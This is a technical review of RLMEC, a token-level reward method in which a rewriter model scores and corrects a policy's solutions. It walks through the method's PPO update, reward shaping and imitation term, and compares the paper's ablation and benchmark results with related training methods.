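A low probability can also mean that a token is unusual. How much this matters depends on how reliably the rewriter copies, and a simple model makes the dependence explicit. Suppose that the rewriter copies a correct token with probability $c$ and otherwise writes freely, choosing that token with probability $q$. The token's score before subtraction and clipping is then

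$$P=c+(1-c)\,q.$$

With $c=0.9$, an ordinary word with $q=0.8$ gets 0.98 and a rare one with $q=0.01$ gets about 0.90. With $c=0.5$, they get 0.90 and about 0.51.

In a wrong rollout, all four of these values give a reward of zero, so harmless but unusual wording is fairly unlikely to be penalised. In a right rollout, the choice of word does change the reward. When $c$ is 0.9, the ordinary word gets a reward of 0.48 and the rare one 0.40. When $c$ is 0.5, they get 0.40 and almost nothing. Training then shifts the policy towards words the rewriter rates as more probable, with no gain in accuracy. Since the rewriter starts as a copy of the policy's own starting model, the policy probably already gives those words high probability. Training is therefore likely to narrow the policy's wording more than change it.

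*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* argues that generating text and judging it are conflicting tasks, and that a reward taken from generation probabilities can credit the wrong tokens. Its alternative, Q-RM, separates the two tasks and learns from preference data to estimate a Q-function, the expected total reward once the policy has chosen a given token. On mathematical reasoning, Q-RM raised average accuracy over an outcome reward model by 5.85 points with PPO and by 4.70 with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Over a token-level process reward model, the gains were 4.56 and 5.73 points, respectively. These results are for the complete method, so they don't show that removing the conflict caused the gains, but they do show that a token score need not come from a model's probability of writing the token.

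### The policy update

RLMEC feeds its token rewards into a modified form of PPO. The derivation starts from a single prefix. Let $R(a)$ be the average reward for choosing token $a$ there. If the rollouts come from an old policy $\pi_{\theta'}$ and the current one is $\pi_\theta$, then the current policy's expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)=\sum_a \pi_{\theta'}(a)\,\rho(a)\,R(a),\qquad \rho(a)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a)}.$$

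The factor $\rho$ is the importance ratio. It reweights old rollouts to represent the current policy: a token that has become twice as likely counts double. The derivative of $\rho$ is $\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so adding up the tokens of all the rollouts gives the gradient that Chen and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_i\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\,R_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\hat y_{i,<t}).$$

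Ordinary PPO refreshes the old policy with every new batch of rollouts, whereas RLMEC uses the reference model as the old policy. The reference model also generates the rollouts, and the released code produces and scores them before the policy's training begins. The ratio therefore measures how far a token's probability has moved since the start of training, rather than since the last batch.

To limit this drift, Chen and colleagues replace $\rho R$ with

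$$\min\big(\rho R,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,R\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 for the 7B policy and 0.4 for the 13B one.

The baker problem has an example of each sign. Suppose training has raised the policy's probability of 7 after "12 - 5 =" from 80% to 90% and lowered its probability of 8 from 20% to 10%.

- **Positive reward.** In a right rollout, the 7 has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and a reward of 0.45. The product is 0.506, and clipping doesn't change it, because 1.125 lies within the allowed band. It could never do so here: even at 100% the ratio would be only 1.25. For the 7B policy, any token that started above 77% is out of reach of the upper limit, and that includes most of the text in a typical solution.
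- **Negative reward.** In a wrong rollout, the 8 has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and a reward of −0.1, so the unclipped product is −0.05. Clipping raises the ratio to 0.7 for the 7B policy, which gives −0.07, and the minimum selects that value. For the 13B policy the figure is −0.06.

If the minimum is the objective, as in PPO, the algorithm differentiates it. Once the clipped term is the smaller one, small changes in the policy no longer affect the minimum, so its gradient is zero. The penalty on the 8 would then stop lowering the token's probability once it had fallen from 20% to 14%, or to 12% for the 13B policy.

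Chen and colleagues, however, describe their rule as a simplification that clips the coefficient of the gradient. Taken literally, this means that −0.07 multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so the update keeps lowering the probability of the 8. The push would be stronger than with the unclipped −0.05, and it would not weaken as the token became rarer. For rewards, the literal rule is milder because it caps the coefficient at $(1+\varepsilon)R$. The stated purpose of clipping is to prevent a large difference between the policy and the reference model. PPO's version does this for both rewards and penalties, but the literal version does it only for rewards.

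### Immediate rewards and later rewards

RLMEC's gradient uses each token's own reward, $R_{i,t}$, in place of the advantage in the standard policy gradient, with no value model and no sum over the rewards of later tokens.

That is an unusual choice. If the aim were to maximise the total of the token rewards, the weight on token $t$ would be the reward-to-go,

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}R_k.$$

Shen and colleagues show why this sum can leave out the rewards before $t$. In an ordinary decision process those rewards are already fixed when the policy chooses the token, and any fixed number $C$ contributes nothing on average:

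$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,C\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=C\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=C\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The argument doesn't extend to later rewards, because the choice of token can change them. By dropping later rewards, RLMEC treats each token as a separate decision given the prefix. Each token's score still contains some information about later events, because the rewriter has the entire rollout in its input and the final answer selects the range.

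The usual way to count later rewards is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at prefix $s_t$, the prediction error at a token is

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

and the advantage estimate is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones,

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ for text is usually 1 or slightly below. With $\lambda=0$, only the token's own prediction error counts, which keeps the noise low but means that any error in the value model directly affects the update. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G_t-V(s_t)$, which is noisier because it relies on the rollout's actual rewards. RLMEC's rule is equivalent to GAE with $\lambda=0$ and a value model that always predicts zero.

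The baker problem illustrates the difference. For simplicity, we count only the penalties. Suppose the policy writes the wrong 8 in 20% of rollouts and then always continues with "8 + 8 = 16". The penalties in each of these rollouts total −0.25. A perfect value model would predict 0.2 × (−0.25) = −0.05 at the start and −0.15 just after the wrong 8.

| Token | RLMEC | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
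| each of "12 - 5 =" | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 8, the result of the first sum | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 8, copied into the second sum | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a perfect value model and $\lambda=0$, the first error receives all of the negative advantage. The penalties on the copied 8 and the 16 drop out because the value model's estimate after the first error already includes them. GAE would thus correct the weakness that RLMEC's scores have after a first mistake. With $\lambda=1$, the four correct opening tokens in this rollout get the same negative advantage as the error. In the other 80% of rollouts they get +0.05 each, so their expected advantage is zero, but it takes many rollouts for the average to approach that.

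Chen and colleagues saw something like this in a version of PPO with a value model. In the number series example, where the reasoning is correct but the final letter is wrong, the method gave the earlier tokens lower rewards than the later ones. They call this contradictory to reality, since the earlier tokens were correct. That is a fair description of the one rollout, but it doesn't show that the method was wrong on average, because an unbiased estimate can still give correct tokens low rewards in a single sample. The stronger argument for RLMEC's choice is that it avoids the memory and difficult training that a value model requires. The scores exist before training starts, so the rewriter needn't be in memory during training either.

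Dropping the later rewards also removes an incentive to pad solutions, which comes from the positive range. A correct solution of 12 tokens at 0.45 each earns 5.4 in total, and one padded to 24 tokens earns 10.8, so an algorithm that maximised the total would learn to pad. Subtracting a value model's prediction would not help, since the total for a longer-than-average solution would still exceed the prediction. With immediate rewards, later tokens add nothing to the reward for an earlier one.

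The drawback is that RLMEC is poor at penalizing a bad plan. Suppose the policy sets out to list hundreds of cases by hand and makes a mistake partway through. The smallest correction fixes the mistake and keeps the plan, so the words that state the plan get a reward of zero in every failed rollout. The policy can learn to avoid the plan only because it leads to right answers, and hence to positive rewards, less often than other plans do, which is the same slow, noisy signal that outcome-only training provides.

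### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to a task usually changes what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the exception in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. If the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

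then a policy that was best before the addition is best after it, and the other way round. This is potential-based shaping.

For text, with $\gamma=1$, the proof is short. When the extra rewards are summed over a response, each intermediate prefix's potential is added when the policy reaches that prefix and subtracted when it moves on, so these potentials cancel. Setting the potential of a finished response to zero leaves $-\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. Every response to the same prompt therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change. Conversely, for any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which adding it changes the best policy, although it may be harmless in many others.

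The most useful potential would be the policy's true chance of success from each prefix. With that potential, each token's shaped reward equals the token's advantage, provided the last token's reward includes the outcome.

The theorem doesn't cover RLMEC's rewards. Chen and colleagues replace the outcome reward with them instead of adding them to it, and the final answer determines only their range. The rewards also don't cancel along a rollout. In the padded solution example, the same prompt and the same right answer give totals of 5.4 and 10.8. Finally, the theorem concerns policies that maximise the total reward, whereas RLMEC's update leaves out everything after the current token.

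It is not hard to construct a case in which the missing guarantee matters. Take again the baker problem with a reference solution that adds first, and suppose that the rewriter consequently gives an opening plus sign a probability of 0.95 and an equally valid minus sign 0.65. Suppose also that the policy succeeds 60% of the time when it adds first and 90% of the time when it subtracts first. Both signs get zero in failed rollouts. Their average rewards are

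$$0.6\times 0.45=0.27\ \text{for the plus sign},\qquad 0.9\times 0.15=0.135\ \text{for the minus sign},$$

so training pushes the policy towards the method at which it is worse. With the plain outcome reward, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.9, and the push would go the other way.

The numbers are invented, and a rewriter that reliably copied valid steps would avoid the problem by scoring the two signs almost equally. RLMEC therefore depends on how well the rewriter copies. The short training run, with one pass over the data at a low learning rate, also limits how far a mistaken preference can move the policy. The imitation term, which trains the policy directly on the corrected solutions, may limit this too.

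## Imitating the corrected answer to keep training stable

A penalty makes a wrong token less likely but doesn't determine which token becomes more likely instead. RLMEC therefore adds a second training signal, the imitation term, which trains the policy to produce the rewriter's corrected solution from the question alone. Chen and colleagues describe the term as a regularization, meaning that it restrains training and keeps it stable. In their experiments, it also accounts for most of the improvement.

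### Where the lost probability goes

An update on token $a$ with coefficient $A$ moves that token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) in proportion to $A(1-\pi(a))$. It also moves the logit of every other token $b$ in proportion to $-A\,\pi(b)$, so a penalty ($A<0$) raises the logits of likely alternatives more than those of unlikely ones.

That is harmless when the right token is the second most likely. But suppose the baker problem is hard for the policy, and after "12 - 5 =" it gives 8 a probability of 60%, 6 a probability of 30% and the correct 7 only 5%. A penalty of −0.1 on the 8 raises the logit of 6 by 0.03 and that of 7 by only 0.005. Other rollouts may contain the 6, which would then be penalized too, but there are many wrong numbers and only a few rollouts per problem.

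Yang and colleagues make the same argument about models that grade each reasoning step. Even when the grader correctly marks down a step, a better one won't necessarily replace it, and finding a better step is itself a hard search problem. They add that negative advantages make gradients noisier and increase the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability.

Two experiments have trained policies without the positive signal. *TLCR* (2024) takes its token rewards from a classifier trained to separate good tokens from bad. When positive rewards were set to zero, responses became shorter, which left fewer tokens to penalize. KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, as did perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. RLMEC's update for each token doesn't depend on later rewards, so the policy has no such direct incentive to stop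 early.

*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a scheme closer to RLMEC's to train models that solve geometry problems from diagrams. A teacher model with access to a correct solution scores each wrong rollout under an instruction to make the smallest possible edits. Training penalizes only the tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the policy does, about 2% of the tokens in wrong rollouts. Correct rollouts get the ordinary GRPO reward. Without that reward, the policy's entropy collapsed, its responses grew to the length limit and its accuracy fell. Responses shrank in the other experiment but grew in this one, as one might expect if penalties don't specify what the policy should produce instead.

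### The imitation term

Chen and colleagues have the rewriter correct wrong rollouts, then compare each corrected solution $\tilde y$ with its rollout by edit distance. Tokens that the correction replaced or added get the weight $\gamma$, and all others get $\phi\gamma$, where $\phi$ is a factor that reduces the weight of unimportant tokens. (These symbols have nothing to do with the discount factor or the rewriter's parameters.) The imitation loss is

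$$L_{\mathrm{IR}}(\theta)=-\sum_j w_j\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j\mid x,\tilde y_{<j}),\qquad w_j=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } \tilde y_j \text{ is an edited token}\\ \phi\gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the policy is conditioned only on the question $x$ and the corrected text so far, it trains under the same conditions as at test time.

The corrected baker solution is "12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 15." The three edited tokens, the two 7s and the 15, each get weight $\gamma$, and the other nine each get $\phi\gamma$, for a total of $3\gamma+9\phi\gamma$. The edited tokens therefore get $1/(1+3\phi)$ of the total weight, which is 25% when $\phi=1$ and 77% when $\phi=0.1$. Unfortunately, the paper gives no values for $\phi$ or for $\gamma$, which also sets the balance between imitation and the token rewards.

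At the first edit, the rollout and the correction share the prefix "12 - 5 =", so imitation and the penalty work together on the same logits. The table uses the hard version of the problem and sets $\gamma$ to 0.1, the same size as the penalty.

| Token | Policy's probability | Push from penalizing 8 | Push from imitating 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | −0.040 | −0.060 | −0.100 |
| 6 | 30% | +0.030 | −0.030 | 0 |
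| 7 | 5% | +0.005 | +0.095 | +0.100 |

With equal weights, the pushes on every token other than 7 and 8 cancel, so the update moves probability from the wrong token to the right one. With a larger $\gamma$, imitation dominates and 6 also loses probability.

Imitation also handles corrections that follow from an earlier one better than the penalties do. The second 7 and the 15 get the full weight $\gamma$, although neither corrects a separate mistake. But the push on a token shrinks as its probability rises. After "12 - 5 = 7.", a policy that can carry a number forward might already give the second 7 a probability of 98%, so the push on it is only $0.02\gamma$, compared with $0.95\gamma$ for the first 7.

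The scheme doesn't account for deletions. If the policy adds a needless step at the end and the correction removes it, the corrected solution contains no replaced or added tokens, so none of its tokens get the higher weight. The token rewards can cover this case, since a good rewriter gives a low probability to the first token of that step.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Chen and colleagues retrained their 13B policies with parts of the method removed. The table shows their accuracies in percent, along with those of the starting models and an average over the four tests. ECQA and ARC test question answering, while GSM8K and the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, test mathematics.

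| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 | 59.12 |
| Imitation alone | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 | 61.11 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 | 61.54 |
| Full method | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 | 61.98 |
| Full method without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 | 40.78 |

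Imitation alone raises the average by 1.99 points. Reinforcement learning without token-level supervision adds another 0.43, and token-level supervision adds 0.44 more. Imitation therefore accounts for about 70% of the full method's 2.86-point gain. Its share is roughly half on ECQA, while on GSM8K imitation alone gains more than the full method because both later additions slightly lower the score.

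The two smaller steps are hard to distinguish from chance. If two versions of the policy differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between their averages a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs adds to this. However, each step raised three of the four scores, which is some evidence of a real effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that imitation alone overfits and that the complete method strikes a better balance, because GSM8K is among the training tasks and the MMLU questions are not. The two methods differ by 0.41 points on GSM8K, or five problems out of 1,319, and by twelve questions out of 974 on MMLU. These differences fit their explanation but are weak evidence for it.

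The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights $\gamma$ and $\phi$. It reports no run with token rewards but equal imitation weights, and it doesn't specify whether removing token-level supervision also makes those weights uniform.

Without imitation (last row), the policy scores below its starting point on all four tests and loses 49 points on GSM8K, so the result isn't due to chance. Its MMLU score of 20.12% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the policy had probably stopped producing usable answers to some questions.

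Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the large search space, which makes it difficult for the policy to find the right behaviour on hard tasks with token rewards alone. That would explain why the policy failed to improve, but not why a policy that could already solve 57% of the problems lost that ability, which requires updates that made it worse.

The positive rewards for right rollouts should have prevented this, as they did for Ye and colleagues, but there may have been too few of them. The paper doesn't give the number of right rollouts, and its algorithm listing runs reinforcement learning over the same records that store the wrong rollouts and their corrections. The rollouts may also have been out of date. Ye and colleagues sampled new ones throughout training, whereas RLMEC's all come from the starting model, so a new kind of error that appears during training never gets a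 penalty. And if the code applies the paper's clipping rule literally, the penalty on a token continues however rare the token becomes.

The difference between the subjects also has a plausible explanation. In question answering, the decisive error is often the letter of an answer. When training lowers the probability of a wrong letter, there are only a few sensible alternatives, one of which is right, whereas probability taken from a wrong number can shift to any other number.

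### Is the imitation covering for weak rewards?

The related-work section of *TLCR* describes RLMEC as having "an inadequate reward model", which creates a "heavy dependency on stronger regularization". *TLCR* reports no experiment on RLMEC to support this, but the ablation confirms the dependency.

It is less clear whether the reward model is to blame. In the hard baker example, the penalty on the 8 was correct, but it still helped the 6 more than the 7. A better reward model would identify mistakes more accurately, but its penalties would contain no more information about what to write instead. Training in *TLCR*, whose classifier scores both good and bad tokens, also became unstable when either the positive or the negative rewards were missing. *TLCR* also uses a KL penalty for regularization, with a coefficient of 0.1.

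A defender of RLMEC can also reply that learning a corrected solution requires only a small change to the policy, because the solution consists mostly of the policy's own words. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on several kinds of solutions to hard problems before training it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The averages below cover four sets of competition problems, with success counted over one attempt in two of the sets and over eight attempts in the other two.

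| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Average, % |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions | 21.2 |
| The model's own rewrites of whole solutions | 28.7 |
| The model's own rollouts up to the first error, with that step replaced | 34.9 |

The untrained model scored 25.1%, so fine-tuning on reference solutions did more harm than reinforcement learning could make up for. The order in the table matches how probable each kind of text was under the base model. Yang and colleagues caution that this correlation may not be causal, but suggest that fitting improbable text shifts probability from the model's likely tokens to its unlikely ones. In their account, stopping early leaves the model in a high-entropy state that produces overly random rollouts, while training longer distorts its existing reasoning patterns. Fine-tuning on single replaced steps kept the entropy close to the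 base model's.

Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of a repaired solution the model should imitate, and the results count against RLMEC's design. Using 235 training problems, they found that imitating everything up to and including the replaced step led to 202 solved problems. Leaving out the text before that step reduced the number to 162, and adding the text after it reduced the number to 111. They think imitating the continuation narrows what the model then explores. RLMEC gives the same low weight to unedited text on both sides of the first error and full weight to later edits. Its solutions are much shorter than the rollouts of nearly 7,000 tokens in that experiment, so the harm is probably smaller.

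A more serious objection is that the word "regularization" doesn't fit the imitation term well. A regularizer normally constrains a model while another part of the objective trains it. In RLMEC, the policy learns new solutions from the imitation term, which brings most of the gain, so one could equally describe the method as fine-tuning on corrected solutions, with token rewards as a modest addition.

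### What other stabilizers hold fixed

The KL penalty in standard RLHF keeps the policy close to the reference model. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) count this as one form of imitation in preference training, because the policy is in effect copying an earlier version of itself.

Its effect on a penalized token is easy to calculate. For a single choice of token with reward $r(a)$, the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

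$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

If only the 8 has a negative reward, the other tokens keep their proportions. If the 8 disappears completely, the 6 rises from 30% to 75%, and the correct 7 only from 5% to 12.5%. The KL penalty would stop the policy from drifting into nonsense and might well have prevented the collapse on GSM8K, but it can't train the policy to answer 7. Chen and colleagues did not test token rewards with a KL penalty instead of imitation. That test would have separated the stabilizing effect of the corrected solutions from what the policy learns from them.

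OpenAI also mixed ordinary next-word training on pretraining text into the PPO updates for some of the InstructGPT models, because preference training had lowered their scores on several public language benchmarks. This preserves the model's ability to predict general text, and it reversed the drops in score better than a stronger KL penalty did. The pretraining text contains no information about how to answer the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

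A supervised term used in preference optimization is more like RLMEC's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss depends on how much the preferred response gains relative to the rejected one, so the loss can decrease while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, much as penalizing the 8 can make the 6 more likely. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response keeps its probability up.

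Liu, Lu and colleagues gave this practice a theoretical basis in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). Over-optimization happens when a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, which are largest for responses unlike those in the preference data. They propose choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data fairly well. This problem reduces to minimising the preference loss plus a supervised loss on responses from a baseline policy, so the supervised term protects against errors in the learned reward. By analogy, RLMEC's imitation term limits the damage when the rewriter scores tokens badly. The analogy is imperfect because the rewriter also writes the corrected solutions, so its mistakes could affect both the token rewards and the imitation term.

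### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning since 2025

Several later methods also train on rollouts and written solutions together, but most take the solutions from a stronger model instead of correcting the policy's own. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts one solution from DeepSeek-R1 into each GRPO group alongside seven rollouts from the policy. LUFFY has no KL penalty, like many recent systems.

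The group comparison makes imitation stronger when more of the model's own rollouts fail. LUFFY subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If the outside solution is right, its advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 when all seven rollouts fail, 0.375 when four succeed, and zero when all succeed.

A second adjustment gives more weight to tokens that have low probability under the policy. An ordinary supervised loss gives the gradient of each token's log-probability a weight of 1. LUFFY's first version instead weighted it by the token's probability $\pi$, so a token at 5% had almost no influence, although the policy has the most to learn from such tokens. Training favoured outside tokens that were already probable under the policy, and entropy collapsed. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$ in the objective raises the gradient weight of a 5% token from 0.05 to 0.22.

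LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Simply adding a supervised loss on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, the method most like RLMEC's, gave 40.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower score to rigid imitation, which also made the responses excessively long.

Other methods weight imitation differently. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) introduces CHORD, which has two versions. One gradually reduces the weight of the supervised loss, and the other keeps it fixed but adds a separate weight for each token. The paper reports that both beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *VLingNav* (2026), a navigation model for robots, uses a fixed weighted sum of the imitation and reinforcement learning losses, and expert routes provide what the paper calls a stabilizing signal.

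Many of the reported advantages over the simpler two-stage sequence depended on faulty baselines. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training software. The worse bug occurred in fine-tuning when the optimizer's data was kept in CPU memory. The software split each batch into parts but passed on only the first part's gradients. The mixed methods ran on other software, so this bug lowered only the results of the baselines they were compared with. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks, with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

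| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

The best published score for a mixed method in the comparison was 53.2%, from SRFT, which sums both losses in every batch, so summing them can do much better than the 40.1% above. SRFT also led slightly on tests outside mathematics, 62.5% to 59.9%. With a Llama model that was weak at mathematics at the start, the two-stage sequence led by 43.7% to 21.5%. Limozin and colleagues didn't test CHORD, so its claimed advantage needs the same check.

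These results concern long solutions from a much stronger model, which a policy may need to learn from before reinforcement learning can help. They don't show whether light corrections are better learned before or during reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues train on them before, and nobody has compared the two approaches for RLMEC.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as which language to reason in. Their method is the closest recent method to RLMEC's imitation term, but it uses no rewards. An editor finds the first violation in a rollout and replaces a few tokens, and the model continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the rollout complies or reaches a stopping condition. The supervised loss covers only the replaced passages, which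 average less than two tokens each, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model on the text between them. This is equivalent to setting $\phi=0$ in RLMEC's imitation term and adding a KL penalty.

Unlike RLMEC's, these comparisons include a test of token weights. The second column gives compliance with the instructions, and the third gives accuracy on olympiad problems without these instructions, to check for damage to other skills.

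| Training | Compliance, % | Olympiad problems, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61 |
| All tokens of the edited rollouts | 40 | 61 |
| Edited tokens only, fixed data | 87 | 57 |
| Edited tokens only, fresh rollouts | 97 | 59 |
| GRPO | 64 | 60 |
| Whole solutions from a stronger model | 92 | 43 |

The second and third rows use the same edited rollouts, but concentrating the loss on the edits more than doubled compliance. Some of that gain may come from the KL penalty, which only the edit-based versions had. The penalty keeps the model likely to reach the point where the edit applies, which may explain why this method can ignore the text before an edit, whereas Yang and colleagues solved 40 fewer problems when they did so.

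Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model trained only on someone else's text can make a small error, land in a context it never trained on, and make further errors there. Correcting the model's own rollouts trains it in contexts it does reach, and using fresh rollouts keeps the corrections current as those contexts change during training. RLMEC corresponds to the fixed-data version. That version did worse than the fresh-rollout version on the trained instructions but much better on kinds of instruction absent from training, with 68% compliance versus 34%.

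## How the rewriting method compared with other training methods

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, RLMEC had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, on both kinds of task and at both model sizes. Its lead over the best alternative was 2.18 points in one comparison but only 0.11 in another. Some of the alternatives were also weaker than they should have been.

### The tests and the alternatives

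The policies were the fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models and MAmmoTH, at 7B and 13B. Most of the improvement over plain LLaMA 2 came from ordinary fine-tuning before the experiments began. At 7B, plain LLaMA 2 averaged 49.15% in question answering and 18.54% in mathematics, while the starting models averaged 58.89% and 36.95%.

Question answering and mathematics each had four test sets. The question-answering sets were ECQA and QASC, which also supplied training problems, and OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which didn't. The mathematics sets were GSM8K and MATH, which also supplied training problems, and SVAMP (simple word problems) and the mathematics part of MMLU, which didn't.

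Chen and colleagues compared RLMEC with these methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on the reference solutions. The starting models had already trained on this kind of data, so this amounts to more of the same.
- **Rejection sampling**, in which the policy writes solutions and then trains on the good ones. Three variants add the reference solutions, Claude 2's corrections or the rewriter's corrections.
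- **Methods that learn from good and bad answers without reinforcement learning.** These are DPO, chain of hindsight (which trains on both kinds of answer together with feedback in words) and FIGA (which gives tokens different weights).
- **PPO**, with and without a value model, which the paper calls a critic. The version without a critic, "vanilla PPO", gives every token in a rollout the same reward.

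The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | 7B, question answering | 7B, mathematics | 13B, question answering | 13B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.80 | 36.75 | 64.92 | 42.19 |
| Rejection sampling | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| … with reference solutions | 60.43 | 36.69 | 65.90 | 42.93 |
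| … with Claude 2's corrections | 60.76 | 37.62 | 66.05 | 43.13 |
| … with the rewriter's corrections | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.69 |
| Chain of hindsight | 58.48 | 37.04 | 65.18 | 41.68 |
| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| FIGA | 54.88 | – | 55.15 | – |
| Vanilla PPO | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| PPO with a critic | 58.58 | 36.36 | – | – |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

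(For the rewriter's corrections in 13B mathematics, the paper prints 42.96, but the four scores average 42.69. Two digits probably got swapped.)

Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds. If two policies differ in correctness on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points in question answering and 0.6 in mathematics from the choice of questions alone. By that measure, RLMEC's lead over the best alternative is fairly convincing for 13B question answering (2.18 points), suggestive for 7B question answering (1.27) and 13B mathematics (1.18), and negligible for 7B mathematics (0.11). Variation between training runs would make all four leads less certain.

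### Fine-tuning on the same corrections

The most informative comparison for RLMEC is with rejection sampling plus the rewriter's corrections, because both methods benefit from Claude 2 and the reference solutions through the rewriter. The rejection-sampling variant with Claude 2's own corrections also uses both sources, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the reference solutions. The PPO runs learn from a discriminative reward model's scores and never train on corrected solutions.

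On the mathematics tests, 7B models did about equally well with RLMEC and with fine-tuning on the corrections. Converting the percentages into problem counts gives 2,128 correct answers out of 8,293 for RLMEC and 2,129 for fine-tuning. RLMEC's average is 0.11 points higher only because the average weights all four tests equally, although MATH has five times as many problems as SVAMP or MMLU.

RLMEC does better elsewhere, particularly on unfamiliar tests. Across both model sizes, it beat fine-tuning on the corrections in all eight comparisons on tests from collections outside the training data, by an average of 1.9 points. On the eight comparisons with familiar tests, its average lead was 0.7 points, and it lost three of them. These results are the paper's best evidence that RLMEC adds something beyond good training data.

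Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, that RLMEC prevents overfitting. Their evidence includes drops in the 7B model's scores after supervised fine-tuning, but these were two questions out of 500 on OpenBookQA and six out of 1,000 on SVAMP. The same training raised the 13B model's scores by 13 and 45 questions, so the evidence that fine-tuning overfits is weak.

It is also unclear how much of RLMEC's lead comes from reinforcement learning. On the four tests used in the 13B ablation, RLMEC beats rejection sampling with the rewriter's corrections by an average of 2.0 points. Training with the imitation term alone beats the same baseline by 1.1 points. More than half the lead therefore appears without token rewards, perhaps because the imitation term can emphasize the edited tokens, or because it leaves out the policy's own correct rollouts.

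### PPO was a weak opponent

Vanilla PPO finished below its starting model in all four columns of the table, and PPO with a critic did so in both of its columns. A lead over PPO therefore partly reflects PPO's decline. In 7B question answering, RLMEC beat vanilla PPO by 6.43 points, and 3.20 of those points came from PPO falling below its starting model. Most of that drop came from QASC, where accuracy fell from 55.40% to 50.22%, and OpenBookQA, where it fell from 52.0% to 43.4%.

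PPO can do much better than this with a similar model. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) started from a 7B LLaMA 2 model tuned on a different set of mathematical solutions and reported these scores on GSM8K:

| Training | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5 |
| PPO with one score per answer | 70.8 |
| PPO with a score per step | 73.2 |

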